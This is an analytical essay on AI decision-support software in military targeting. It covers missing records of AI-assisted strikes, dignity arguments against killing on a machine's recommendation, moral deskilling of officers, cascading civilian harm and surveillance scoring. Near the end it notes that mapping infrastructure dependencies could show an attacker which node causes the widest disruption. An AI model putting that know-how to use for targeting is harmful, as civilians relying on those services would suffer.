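To judge whether decision support reduces civilian harm, researchers need to know which strikes used AI, and the US military may not know this itself. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An official had said publicly that machine learning helped to find the targets of that night's attacks, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked whether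 AI had played a part in this strike, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing". The promise that software would leave a clear record of each decision has not come true so far, at least in this case.

A useful record would include, for each strike, what the software displayed, the type of target, the rules of engagement and the number of civilians killed, as counted by both the military and an independent source. Researchers could then compare units that received the software at different times while the rules stayed the same, which the Somalia data don't allow. They would also need records of cancelled attacks. If an officer calls off a strike because the software has detected a family, a study of completed strikes alone would miss the lives saved.

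To measure the software's effect on total civilian harm, researchers would have to estimate how many strikes the force would have carried out without it. This is difficult, though planning documents and staffing records would help.

Much of this would be fairly easy to record. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already attaches a standard notice to AI-generated intelligence, and staff could copy that notice into the file for each strike. Congress also requires the Pentagon to report on civilian harm. In its latest report, the Pentagon accepts that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, as Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes. Congress could require the next report to list any use of AI.

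Even good data would show only how the software performs under a particular policy. Supporters and critics can agree that no tool makes an unlawful policy lawful. Palantir argues that Maven is critical to protecting civilians and helps the military to win wars responsibly, which assumes a military that wants to do both. If a force has orders to attack ambulances, software that recognises the red crescent will help it to find them. Under the limit reported in Gaza, of up to 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter, an officer could have approved a strike even with a perfect forecast that it would kill 19 civilians.

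## Human dignity and killing on a machine's recommendation

Even if decision support found only lawful targets, forecast civilian harm accurately and led to fewer deaths than in any earlier war, as its supporters hope, some philosophers and lawyers would object to some of the killing because of how a person or machine decided on it. They usually put this objection in terms of human dignity. They developed it against autonomous weapons, so it is less clear how far it applies when a person approves the strike.

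### What dignity means

Human dignity is the worth that every person has as a person. In ethics, largely because of Immanuel Kant, it means a status that forbids treating anyone as a mere thing. Article 1 of Germany's constitution declares dignity inviolable, and in 2006 the country's Constitutional Court relied on it to strike down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court reasoned that this would treat the passengers as objects in an operation to save other people. But it saw no such violation if only the hijackers were on board, because the state would then be responding to what they had chosen to do. Even on this strict view, killing an attacker need not violate the attacker's dignity.

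Dignity is also a reason for thinking that people have human rights. The United Nations Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights both refer to it in this way. Treaties differ on whether it is a right in itself, as Heyns (2017) explains in *Autonomous Weapons in Armed Conflict and the Right to a Dignified Life*. The European Convention on Human Rights does not list it, while Article 5 of the African Charter gives every individual a right to respect for their dignity. The commission that interprets the African Charter has stated that machine autonomy in "the selection of human targets" should be subject to meaningful human control. That wording could cover software that only proposes targets, though the commission's comments do not bind states as a treaty does.

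In IHL, dignity appears mainly as a standard of humane conduct. The principle of humanity, which lawyers usually describe as the counterweight to military necessity, aims to limit suffering and protect life and dignity in war. It most clearly protects people who are out of the fight. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions forbids "outrages upon personal dignity" against prisoners, the wounded and others who take no active part in hostilities. For soldiers who are still fighting, the principle underlies the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. That ban concerns the injuries a weapon causes, which do not depend on who or what chose the target.

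The Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899, covers gaps in the treaties. Under the version in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants whom no treaty rule protects. Some lawyers treat the clause as a reminder that a practice is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. Others think humanity and public conscience can themselves make a weapon unlawful. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, oppose these weapons but doubt that campaigners should rely on such a disputed clause. They still cite public opinion, including a 2018 poll in which 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. Because that poll was about machines in control, it is weak evidence of what the public conscience dictates when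 an officer has the final say.

The law protects dignity in several ways, but no rule clearly makes killing a lawful target illegal because of how the attacker chose him. The case against killing on a machine's recommendation therefore has to be mainly moral.

### The argument against letting a machine decide

Better engineering could answer many objections to autonomous weapons, such as that they confuse civilians with soldiers. It could not answer the dignity objection, which does not depend on the machines' mistakes. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) takes this distinction from the ICRC. Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, similarly separates whether machines can target properly from whether they should. The argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

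1. Every person has dignity, including an enemy whom the law permits soldiers to kill.
2. Killing someone respects their dignity only if somebody recognises them as a person and weighs the reasons for sparing them.
3. A machine can do neither.
4. Killing that a machine decides on therefore violates dignity.

Heyns compares war with criminal justice to defend the demand that someone weigh the case. Mandatory death sentences are widely seen as violating the right to life because a legislature has decided in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. Someone who programs an autonomous weapon also makes decisions in advance about people in hypothetical situations. Heyns adds that we would not let computers pass sentence even if lawyers couldn't tell their rulings from a judge's. The comparison is imperfect because a defendant is entitled to an individual assessment of guilt, while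 IHL lets soldiers kill enemy combatants for belonging to the enemy's forces, regardless of what each has done.

According to Heyns's summary, the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that IHL implicitly permits lethal force only after a deliberate human decision. On this view, commanders have no authority to kill without thinking, so they cannot delegate that authority to a machine. Asaro concludes that we cannot accept "an automated system making the decision to take a human life" (quoted in Kahn 2022). His legal premise is contestable because the treaties do not specify who must make the decision, though the moral argument could survive without it.

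The claim that machines can't recognise someone as a person is about understanding, so impressive outputs don't refute it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that appreciating the value of a life requires having projects of one's own and knowing that one will die. A language model can write movingly about grief, but on their view this doesn't show that anything matters to it. It is an open question whether a future machine could meet their standard. The answer matters less for decision support, because a person can supply the understanding.

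Skerker and colleagues give another explanation of why an autonomous attack wrongs a soldier. They think soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can bear duties in return. They compare this with a client who lets an accountant see confidential papers. The client's permission does not allow the accountant to send the papers to another firm. Similarly, an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon passes the permission to kill to something that could never have received it. This account fits volunteers best. Conscripts do much of the fighting in many wars, but Skerker and colleagues leave their case to a more complex argument, which they do not give.

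### Killing as a system

*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) examines the whole process of killing and argues that some of the worst killing in history was cold and orderly. This is a response to supporters of autonomous weapons, who often point out that machines feel no rage and take no revenge. In the Second Boer War, British forces under Herbert Kitchener hunted guerrillas in systematic drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders treated the body count as a measure of progress, which encouraged troops to kill people they had very loosely classified as enemies.

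Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons violate dignity through the process of targeting, whatever its physical effect. A piloted drone and an autonomous one can fire the same missile and cause the same wounds, but the autonomous drone attacks a person whom a system has identified as a target from statistical patterns, and that system cannot assess the person's moral worth. They stress that they are not equating autonomous weapons with genocide.

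These cases are especially relevant to decision support because they show that a process can treat people as things even when humans approve every step. They are weaker evidence that systematic methods cause cruelty. Kitchener aimed to clear the countryside of anything that could sustain the guerrillas, including women and children, and a less organised army with the same aim might have been just as cruel. Systematic methods can also restrain killing, as no-strike lists do. Renic and Schwarz accept that many such methods are harmless and object to "intensified" ones, in which calculation and classification for the purpose of killing come to dominate. That description would fit a ranked list of men with a daily quota of strikes, but not a no-strike list of hospitals.

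### Whether the argument condemns too much

Artillerymen in 1916 often fired at map references and never learned who was there. If respecting people's dignity requires considering each of them individually, artillery has violated it for centuries, and so has almost every bomb dropped on a barracks. Few people believe that all shelling of enemy troops is wrong for this reason.

Heyns's own requirement is less demanding. Somebody must deliberate at some point in the process leading to an attack, but not about every release of force. A battery commander who decides that shelling a particular trench tonight is really necessary can meet this requirement without thinking about each soldier in it. Skerker and colleagues give the example of a missile officer on a submarine, who sees nothing of the people the missile will kill but can still think seriously about the gravity of killing them.

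This weaker requirement permits artillery, but also some highly automated weapons. A commander who releases one over a column of tanks in an empty desert may have thought about the column as carefully as the battery commander thought about the trench. Heyns similarly accepts that a human may still have meaningful control if a person identifies the target and the weapon works in a confined space and strikes soon after release. The argument is therefore better at identifying thoughtless killing than a class of weapons. Kahn also argues, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, that opponents have struggled to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always incompatible with dignity. Saxton (2016) had already complained in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?* that both sides often caricature the weapons and misunderstand how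 forces use them.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that an autonomous weapon doesn't decide anything, because it only executes targeting rules that humans have programmed. Renic and Schwarz reply that engineers train these systems instead of writing every rule, so nobody may have chosen the pattern that makes a particular man a target. They returned to the dispute in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025), part of a symposium on Heller's work. Heller is right that talk of machines deciding can be misleading. But if dignity requires someone to deliberate about an attack, an engineer's earlier deliberation about a targeting rule does not meet that requirement.

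### Whether dignity adds anything

Another objection is that it makes no difference to the dead whether anyone considered them first. Rosert and Sauer answer that mindless killing strips people of their right to recognition as human beings in death. A legal example makes this more plausible. Suppose a judge sentences a guilty man to five years without opening the file, and a careful judge would have given the same sentence. The man serves no extra time, yet he can fairly complain about how the judge treated him. So a person can be wronged without being worse off. The example doesn't prove that soldiers have a similar claim, because a defendant has a right to a hearing and a soldier under fire does not.

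Koch, in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, suggests that autonomous weapons might even protect dignity. Imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly and in degrading conditions, whereas a precise machine might kill immediately. That would be an improvement, but it would come from the weapon's precision, and a person can use a precise weapon too.

The same reply answers much of the argument from lives saved. If software spots civilians better than people do, it can advise an officer instead of replacing one. But saving lives conflicts with keeping the decision in human hands when people would die waiting for the officer. Suppose a rocket crew will hit a town before anyone can read the file. Heyns would accept some loss of life for the sake of dignity, and compares this with the ban on torture, which human rights law maintains even where torture might save lives. The comparison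 is not convincing in this case. Torturing a prisoner is wrong whoever approves it, whereas an officer with one more minute could lawfully kill the rocket crew with the same missile. Letting people in the town die because the officer lacked that minute would be hard to justify to them.

Critics also suspect that appeals to dignity are redundant. If an attack unlawfully kills a civilian, calling it an affront to dignity seems to add emphasis but no new complaint. If it lawfully kills a soldier, they see no wrong. Rosert and Sauer reject this second point because they think soldiers have a claim of their own, which only dignity explains. Campaigners who rely on the rule of distinction instead imply that machines may kill soldiers freely once they can tell them apart from civilians.

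Dignity is a vague term. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls it an "integrative and open concept", and Kahn considers it hard to put into practice. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) collects and questions sweeping statements about dignity by Asaro, Heyns and Human Rights Watch. Rosert and Sauer reply that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are vague too, and lawyers still use them. This only partly answers the objection, because armed forces have decades of manuals and practice on proportionality and almost none on what dignity requires when they choose targets.

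Rosert and Sauer also argue that dignity is a good campaigning message, and quote Amanda Sharkey's remark that it evokes "a strong visceral response". That may be true, but it doesn't show that the argument is sound. Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) treats dignity as one of several kinds of objection, alongside IHL compliance and global stability. Someone who doubts the dignity argument can therefore still oppose the weapons on other grounds.

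### Three strikes on the same man

With decision support, a human being approves the attack. Three hypothetical strikes test whether that approval is enough to protect the target's dignity. In each, the target is a 31-year-old rocket unit commander, asleep and alone in a farmhouse. He is a lawful target, software found him through his telephone traffic, and the same bomb kills him and nobody else.

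- **Deliberated strike:** An officer spends forty minutes on the file. The officer reads the intercepted calls, asks whether soldiers could capture the man and learns that the nearest patrol is two days away. His unit will probably fire again in the morning, and the officer approves the strike.
- **Listed strike:** The man is entry 14 of 60 on a screen. An officer sees a score of 0.96 and the words "no civilians", and approves within five seconds without opening the file.
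- **Automatic strike:** The software sends entry 14 straight to an armed drone, and nobody sees it before the bomb falls.

| | Deliberated | Listed | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is lawful and only he dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software reduced him to data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who can understand killing approved the strike on him | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone considered him as a person | Yes | No | No |
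| Someone weighed reasons for sparing him | Yes | No | No |

In a 2025 report, Human Rights Watch objected that autonomous weapons rely on algorithms that "reduce people to data points". This happened in all three strikes, and intelligence services did it with card indexes long before they had computers. The deliberated strike differs from the other two because the officer looked beyond the data and thought about the man.

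Heyns would accept the deliberated strike and object to the automatic one, as would Skerker and colleagues. Heyns would probably disagree with them about the listed strike. Skerker and colleagues write that what matters is the capacity to act for moral reasons, "not the exercise of that capacity". The officer has this capacity, so on their account the listed strike does not wrong the man in the way the automatic one does.

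Heyns argues that someone must apply their mind to the decision to kill, and that a power to override a machine is real only if a person has time to decide. On this view, a strike on a man from a machine-generated list resembles an automatic strike. The only person who made a real choice affecting him was whoever set the score at which names reach the list. That person chose months earlier and in the abstract, much as a legislature does when it makes a death sentence mandatory.

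There is a good reason not to require deliberation before every decision to kill. A soldier who shoots an armed enemy in a doorway has half a second and weighs very little, yet few people would say that the soldier has treated the enemy as a thing. But requiring only the capacity for moral reasoning sets too low a standard. An officer who approved all sixty entries on the list by holding down a key would have that capacity throughout but would not use it, and would have approved each strike whatever the file contained. The soldier at least sees the enemy and could hold fire if the enemy dropped his weapon.

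A more defensible standard requires someone to give the target as much consideration as the circumstances allow. Under this standard, the soldier in the doorway is excused, but the strike on the listed man is wrong because he was asleep and the officer could have opened the file. The standard would also allow a five-second approval of a strike on a launcher that is about to fire. It resembles Article 57's duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it also requires the officer to consider whether to kill the man even after confirming that he is a lawful target.

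If the officer had forty minutes and used five seconds, the officer failed the man. If the force gave the officer only five minutes for sixty names, no officer could have done much better, and the people who set that pace are at fault. Human approval is therefore compatible with dignity but doesn't guarantee it. Heyns similarly thinks the dignity objection disappears where human control is meaningful, and that there may then even be a duty to use the technology.

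### Combatants, civilians and mercy

The law permits killing a combatant in his sleep, and dignity doesn't restore the protection he has lost. Under the dignity argument, he can claim at most that somebody should ask whether his death is necessary. Even that goes beyond IHL as many states interpret it, because they deny any general duty to capture an enemy fighter instead of killing him.

Considering a target as a person matters far more for a civilian whom software has wrongly listed as a fighter than for an actual fighter. Renic and Schwarz point out that fixed categories deny people the chance to show their innocence. An officer who opens the civilian's file to consider him as a person may notice that he is a nurse, so the review that respects his dignity is also the one that accurate targeting requires.

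Heyns thinks that civilians killed incidentally are even more clearly reduced to objects than the targets are. Suppose the rocket commander's nine-year-old nephew is asleep in the next room. The screen shows him as a 1 under expected civilian deaths. An officer who learns that he is a child who leaves for school at seven has an obvious reason to wait until eight. The duty to take precautions may also require waiting, but the officer can comply only after asking who the expected victim is.

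Skerker and colleagues try to extend their account to such civilians. They reason that civilians want their own army to defend them, and so can be treated as accepting the risk of proportionate attacks by the other side. But this reasoning works only for civilians who have an army fighting for them. It hardly applies to a family living under an armed group that they never chose and that does not protect them.

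Heyns also values the chance of mercy. A person can decide that an attack is "lawful, but it's awful" and refuse to carry it out. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could have earned a Knight's Cross by shooting down a damaged American bomber, but he escorted it to safety instead. A machine set to use all the force that the law allows would have fired. Heyns concludes that taking people out of the decision removes a second barrier to killing, after the law.

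People can also be crueller than the law allows, sometimes to avenge friends, and software has no such motive. Skerker and colleagues note that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern with motives would favour machines. Decision support could offer some protection against both human cruelty and a machine's lack of mercy. Officers could be allowed to remove names from a vetted list but not add any, which would leave room for mercy while preventing them from adding someone out of anger. An angry officer could still fail to remove a name that should come off.

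To show mercy, a person also needs to see some reason for it. Stigler could see that the aircraft was crippled, but a file that shows only why a man is dangerous gives an officer little reason to spare him. Suppose the rocket commander had told his brother on the phone that he planned to desert on Friday. Software trained to find threats might discard that call as irrelevant, even though an officer deciding whether to wait would want to know about it.

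### Effects on the people who approve

Killing on a machine's recommendation may also change the people who approve it. Heyns treats this as a matter of their own dignity, because dignity includes the ability to make moral choices and take responsibility for them. To explain how people lose this ability, Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken moral restraint.

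In the first, which Kelman called "authorization", people do what they would otherwise refuse to do because an authority approves. Renic and Schwarz think that software can acquire this kind of authority because it appears neutral and superior, which fits the experiments on deference. In "routinization", procedure breaks the work into small tasks, so the moral question rarely comes up. An officer with sixty entries checks whether each has a grid reference and a legal stamp, and may never ask whether the man listed should die. In "dehumanization", those who kill no longer see their victims as human. Kelman thought this also harms the killers, who stop seeing themselves as people making choices.

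Renic and Schwarz find all three in the American drone programme, where people made the decisions. An intelligence source described the attitude of special operations staff towards the people they hunted: "They have no rights. They have no dignity." The source added that analysts eventually stopped using targets' names. President Obama later recalled that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

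This evidence is suggestive but mixed. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that many drone crews have described intimacy with the people they watched, and severe psychological strain. They place the dehumanisation mainly at the level of policy, possibly because the crews saw their targets eating with their children, while people further away saw only names and numbers. If so, software that condenses weeks of surveillance into one line could make officers who approve strikes more detached than drone crews, though nobody seems to have measured this.

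Schwarz applies the argument to decision support in an interview, Tank's *Elke Schwarz*. Schwarz accepts that Lavender and the Gospel are not autonomous weapons, but argues that such systems place people in an accelerated chain of action that erodes moral restraint. Nadibaidze and colleagues also list the erosion of moral agency as a risk of these systems. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses Kelman's work to examine "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. For example, an officer who has agreed with a program for a year may find it harder to assess a doubtful case alone.

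Cappuccio and colleagues, cited by Renic and Schwarz, argue however that letting autonomous weapons make the decision could spare soldiers moral injury, the lasting distress of having acted against one's conscience. Even a small part in the process can harm people. Claude Eatherly, an American pilot with a fairly minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima, suffered immense guilt and became a psychiatric patient.

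Rosert and Sauer worry that a society in which nobody carries this burden may lose touch with what killing involves. They may be right, but keeping officers in the process so that they suffer on everyone else's behalf would come close to using them as mere means, and so to violating their dignity. A better reason to keep them there is that someone who understands what a strike will do can refuse it. That understanding may distress them, and armed forces should treat the distress as an injury.

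A force could test whether approving strikes weakens officers' judgement by giving them practice files in their first and sixth months. Each set would contain the same share of unlawful or doubtful targets, and the force would compare how many targets the officers refused and why. If they refused fewer of the unlawful or doubtful ones in the sixth month, the force could try shorter tours and shorter target lists.

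## Effects on communities

Strikes also change the communities they hit. Suppose the invented cold store held only apples, and the bomb killed two packers. The military's record would show two civilian deaths and one destroyed building. The growers would have nowhere to keep the rest of the harvest and would have to sell it within days for whatever they could get. Forty packers would lose their winter wages, and those who moved away to find work would take their children out of the school. People might also ask which neighbour had told the enemy that the store held rockets, because they would have no way of knowing that software had picked it out from satellite photographs.

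Only some harm to communities clearly counts under the law's proportionality rule. A wrecked school counts as damage to a civilian object, but it is much less clear that the lost lessons count. ILA American Branch's *Recalibrating the Proportionality Calculus to Include Mental Collateral Damage* objects that "injury" in this rule means physical injury, which leaves out psychological harm. Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *Strengthening the protection of civilian infrastructure in armed conflict*, adds that some damage to the social fabric of communities is hard to measure and likely to span generations. Software that forecasts harm works with quantities, so its forecasts tend to omit losses that nobody has measured.

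### From a fallen power line to a closed clinic

Reverberating effects are harms that follow from an attack's direct damage. Orr, writing for the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, says these effects have killed far more civilians in recent conflicts than the attacks themselves.

Suppose a bomb destroys an enemy radar on a hill and brings down the power line beside it. Nobody is hurt, just as the collateral damage estimate predicted. In this invented case, the harm comes later:

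1. **Day 1:** The line fed the pumps that supply the town's water. They switch to a generator with enough diesel for two days.
2. **Day 3:** The diesel runs out and the taps go dry. Families buy untreated river water from carts.
3. **Day 6:** The first patients with severe diarrhoea reach the clinic, which has twelve beds.
4. **Day 9:** The clinic has fifty patients and no running water. Its own generator is short of diesel, because everyone in town now wants some.
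5. **Day 11:** The clinic closes. A woman in labour has to travel 40 kilometres to the nearest hospital.

Most of these steps have happened in Sudan, where the army is fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. *Sudan* (2025), a report by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, describes what happened after a projectile hit the Rabak power plant on 16 February 2025. Water pumps stopped, and people got most of their water from donkey carts. A cholera outbreak began four days later. More than 2,700 patients came to the treatment centre at Kosti Teaching Hospital. Staff had to treat some of them on the floor, and 92 died.

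Something similar happened around the capital that May. The Peninsula's *Power outage disrupts medical care in Sudan's Omdurman* (2025) cites MSF as saying that drone strikes on three power stations left two hospitals without electricity or water. Al-Monitor's *Sudan's RSF attacks army amid cholera outbreak* (2025) cites health ministry figures of more than 2,700 cholera infections and 172 deaths in a week across six states, with 90 per cent of cases in Khartoum state.

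Cholera is endemic in Sudan, so some of these people might have died anyway. A coordinator whom MSF (2025) interviewed gave several reasons for the Khartoum outbreak, including the loss of power at water treatment stations. The link between power loss and cholera is clearer in Kosti, because the cases came so soon after the pumps stopped. None of these accounts mentions decision support software, but they are evidence of the harm that an estimate of direct deaths leaves out, whether a person or software produces it.

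### How much an attacker must foresee

In its 2024 report on challenges to IHL, the ICRC counts all reasonably foreseeable indirect harm as incidental harm, which an attacker must weigh. It complains that some states exclude long-term effects. Morais Figueiredo sees a "growing consensus" for the ICRC's view but accepts that state practice is not entirely transparent or consistent. *Proportionality and precautions in attack* (2017) had described a growing consensus nine years earlier, and found the precise scope of the duty unclear.

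Some indirect harm to civilians is easy to recognise. Lieber Institute's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* gives the example of military targets near a station that supplies a town's drinking water, and argues that even an untalented commander would see that damage to the station affects the town. According to Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace*, the ICRC applies the same reasoning to a power grid that soldiers and civilians share, counting the civilians' loss of electricity even though the grid itself is a lawful target.

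Harm that depends on other people's choices is harder to deal with. The hypothetical clinic would have stayed open if a repair crew had reached the line, or if the defending army had shared its diesel. An attacker could reasonably treat the closure as less likely than the failure of the pumps and give it less weight, but that doesn't justify ignoring it. If each of the four steps after the power cut has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 41 per cent chance of happening. If the chain would kill thirty people, the expected toll is about twelve, compared with zero in the estimate.

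Which effects of an attack are foreseeable also depends on what the attacker can find out, and Morais Figueiredo argues that better technology makes more of them foreseeable. If software shows a commander that a power line supplies water pumps, the commander can't claim that the loss of water was a surprise. The ICRC holds that attackers must take all feasible measures to learn how a strike on shared infrastructure would affect essential services, so a force that chose not to buy such software to avoid this knowledge would have a poor excuse.

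By August 2024, 87 states had also endorsed a 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which commits them to take reasonably foreseeable indirect effects into account. The declaration creates no new legal duties.

### Living under observation

Targeting can change a community even where no bombs fall. An intelligence service collects data on everybody to find a few thousand fighters by machine, as Israel reportedly did for Lavender. In a fictional case from Airwars, a man called Christo scores seven out of ten, just enough for the system to classify him as a member of the enemy's army. The evidence includes six calls to soldiers in two weeks, three trips near a base, and the fact that about 30 per cent of his Facebook contacts are in the army. Such evidence could fit anyone who has kept in touch with old classmates in a town where the army recruits locally.

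Christo could lower his score by dropping those friends and taking a longer route to work. If other people guessed how the system worked, many would do the same. A shopkeeper might stop giving credit to soldiers' families, and a woman might stop phoning her brother. Since armies don't publish their scoring rules, people would probably avoid far more than the software penalises.

*The Drone Interface* (Edney-Browne, 2020), a doctoral thesis, draws on interviews from 2017 with Afghans who had lived under American drones, some of them in refugee camps in Greece, and with five veterans of the drone programme. Edney-Browne read the transcripts in full and chose excerpts for relevance, without using coding software to sort or count the answers.

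Abdul Qodus, a farmer from Wardak province who lost his brother in a drone attack, said neighbours visited each other less and no longer followed the custom of staying overnight to comfort bereaved families. Ahmad, a volunteer teacher from another village in the province, said young men had stopped meeting to joke late into the summer nights. "Life is like being in a prison," he said. "But the prison is big." Another interviewee, Shanaky, described hurrying through weddings. In one village, families shared an irrigation pipe and drew lots for turns through the day and night. If Mohammed, a farmer there, heard a drone during a night turn, he switched off his torch and went home. The water ran to waste, and his wheat dried out before his next turn.

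These interviews can't show how common such changes were. Some of the Afghans also hoped that taking part would help end American violence in their country. It is also hard to separate the effect of being watched from the fear of being bombed. Still, the changes were specific and involved serious losses, such as a farmer letting his wheat die, and people from different villages described similar ones. People's beliefs about the drones also mattered. According to Edney-Browne, American soldiers exaggerated what the cameras could see, and those claims spread among Afghans.

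The drones had human operators and did not score anyone, but people still gave up innocent habits because a distant observer might misread them. Scoring could make people cautious about phone calls as well as torches. This caution could also distort the data. If most farmers stay indoors at night, a midwife who still goes out becomes more unusual, and software designed to detect unusual behaviour will give her a higher score.

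Collecting no data on civilians would be dangerous too. In its 2025 submission to the UN, the ICRC recommends datasets on where civilians are and how they move and behave, because attackers need this information to distinguish civilians from military targets. They can do much of this with only a count of people by street and hour, without names or call records. A force could keep the counts and delete the rest, though in a hamlet of six houses even a count may reveal who is at home.

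### Evacuation, checkpoints, detention and aid

Software can also inform decisions that don't involve an attack. There is less public evidence about these uses than about targeting, and the clearest examples come from Israel.

An army that orders civilians to leave an area needs to know whether they have gone. In October 2023 the New York Times described an Israeli system that used mobile phone signals to estimate how many people remained in parts of northern Gaza. When the electricity fails, phones go dead and a crowded district can look empty. Planners who trust the estimate may then bomb the district expecting few deaths. Software could also propose which districts to empty and by which roads, and a bad choice of road could send families into shellfire, but there is little public evidence that any army uses software this way. Attackers have a duty to warn civilians, and those who stay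 behind are still civilians. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power to evacuate an area unless the population's security or imperative military reasons demand it. In besieged areas, the parties must try to agree on the evacuation of certain civilians, such as the sick.

Facial recognition is already in use at checkpoints. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Israeli forces in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, used a system called Red Wolf to scan Palestinians' faces and help decide who could pass. An occupying power may restrict movement for security, but human rights law requires the restriction to be necessary and proportionate. If 5,000 people pass a checkpoint each day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, soldiers will stop five people a day for no good reason, and one of them may miss a hospital appointment.

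Soldiers at checkpoints also sometimes shoot people they have misjudged. *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas* (2025), which Morais Figueiredo co-wrote for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cites research on the equipment meant to prevent this. This equipment tends to work either very close up, like pepper spray, or far away, like vehicle barriers, but most incidents may happen at distances in between. Better facial recognition would not help a driver forty metres away who misunderstands a signal to stop.

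The ICRC expects future detention operations to use AI to help decide whom to hold, and there is already at least one reported case. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that Israeli facial recognition had picked out the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint in Gaza. He said he was beaten and interrogated for two days before his release. The software apparently recognised him correctly, so the problem was his place on a list of wanted people, and more accurate facial recognition would not have fixed it.

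In occupied territory, the Fourth Geneva Convention allows civilians to be interned only for imperative reasons of security and gives them a right of appeal. The ICRC holds that only human authorities can properly decide whether and for how long to detain someone, partly because age and health matter. It also wants them to keep direct contact with detainees. Unlike someone targeted by a drone, a detained man can explain that he was phoning his brother, but only if somebody asks. Even if he is released, he has lost the time he spent in detention, and soldiers may detain him again at the next checkpoint if staff leave him in the records as a suspected fighter.

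The documented systems used for aid mostly share information. Humanitarian organisations tell the warring parties where their sites are, and UNIDIR proposes a standard format, including coordinates, function, emblem and contact person, that military planning systems could use directly. Software could also rank convoys by security risk, but this appears to be only a possibility so far. The parties must allow and facilitate rapid and unimpeded passage of impartial relief for civilians in need, though they may inspect it. Delays can seriously harm civilians. MSF's *El Obeid drone attacks* (2026) reports that some displaced people in that Sudanese city live on just over a litre of water a day. If software wrongly flagged a tanker carrying 10,000 litres, the soldiers who held it back would be stopping a day's water for about 9,000 people.

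### Whether a group can be wronged

When a village gives up its evening visits, each person loses some company. Some philosophers would say that the village loses something too, because certain goods exist only when people share them, such as a language, a market or the custom of sitting with the bereaved. An attacker can destroy such a good while taking fairly little from each person, so the group has a complaint that no member has alone. The Genocide Convention reflects a similar idea in law by protecting national, ethnic, racial and religious groups "as such".

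The usual objection to the idea of group harm is that only a group's members can suffer. Suppose an army moves a village's 400 inhabitants to 400 different towns and gives each an equally good house and job. If they miss one another, each has suffered a loss that can be counted. If none of them minds, it is hard to see who has been wronged, even though the village is gone. A defender of group harm could point to children who will never learn the village's dialect, but those children are individuals too.

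The objection is persuasive about who suffers, but an army still can't work out the total harm by estimating each strike separately and adding up the results. Suppose a town has ten wells and an army destroys them in ten attacks. Losing the first well makes the queues longer, but losing the last leaves no water. Ten estimates that each assumed the other nine wells were working would miss most of the harm. Similarly, one neighbour's absence hardly matters to a widow in mourning, but if all her neighbours stay away, she is alone. A fair total has to count what each person loses given what everyone else has already lost.

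UNIDIR suggests that commanders set a "strategic proportionality" guideline, a policy limit on the cumulative damage an operation may do to civilian life. People can support this limit without believing that groups have moral claims of their own. There is reason to be cautious about such claims, because those who speak for a community may defend customs that harm some of its members. People who accept that a group can be wronged may also conclude that it can be guilty, which is close to the reasoning that raises a man's score because of his neighbours.

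### Mapping what civilians depend on

To estimate cumulative harm, planners need to know which services depend on which. Zhou and Greipl propose decision support that would help engineers map both where infrastructure is and how it connects. In a simple version, engineers would record every power line, pump and clinic, link each one to whatever supplies it, and note how long it can run on reserves. Before a strike on the radar in the earlier example, a planner would delete the nearby power line from the map. The software would then list what stops working, when, and for how many people. The planner could choose a smaller bomb or another angle of attack, or arrange for someone to deliver diesel to the pumps.

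Such a map could also help an attacker choose which part of a shared system to hit. Morais Figueiredo notes that damage nearer the source of supply can disrupt a service far more than damage downstream. If a barracks draws power from a city's grid, destroying its local transformer might cut off 200 homes, while destroying the main substation might cut off 60,000.

No armed force is publicly known to have used such a map regularly. In 2024 Zhou and Greipl called AI tools designed specifically to protect civilians "largely a lacuna", and in 2026 Morais Figueiredo relayed a suggestion that advanced militaries could lead in developing tools to forecast indirect harm. An armed force may have gone further in secret, since most methods for estimating collateral damage are classified, but outsiders understand these methods to focus on direct harm.

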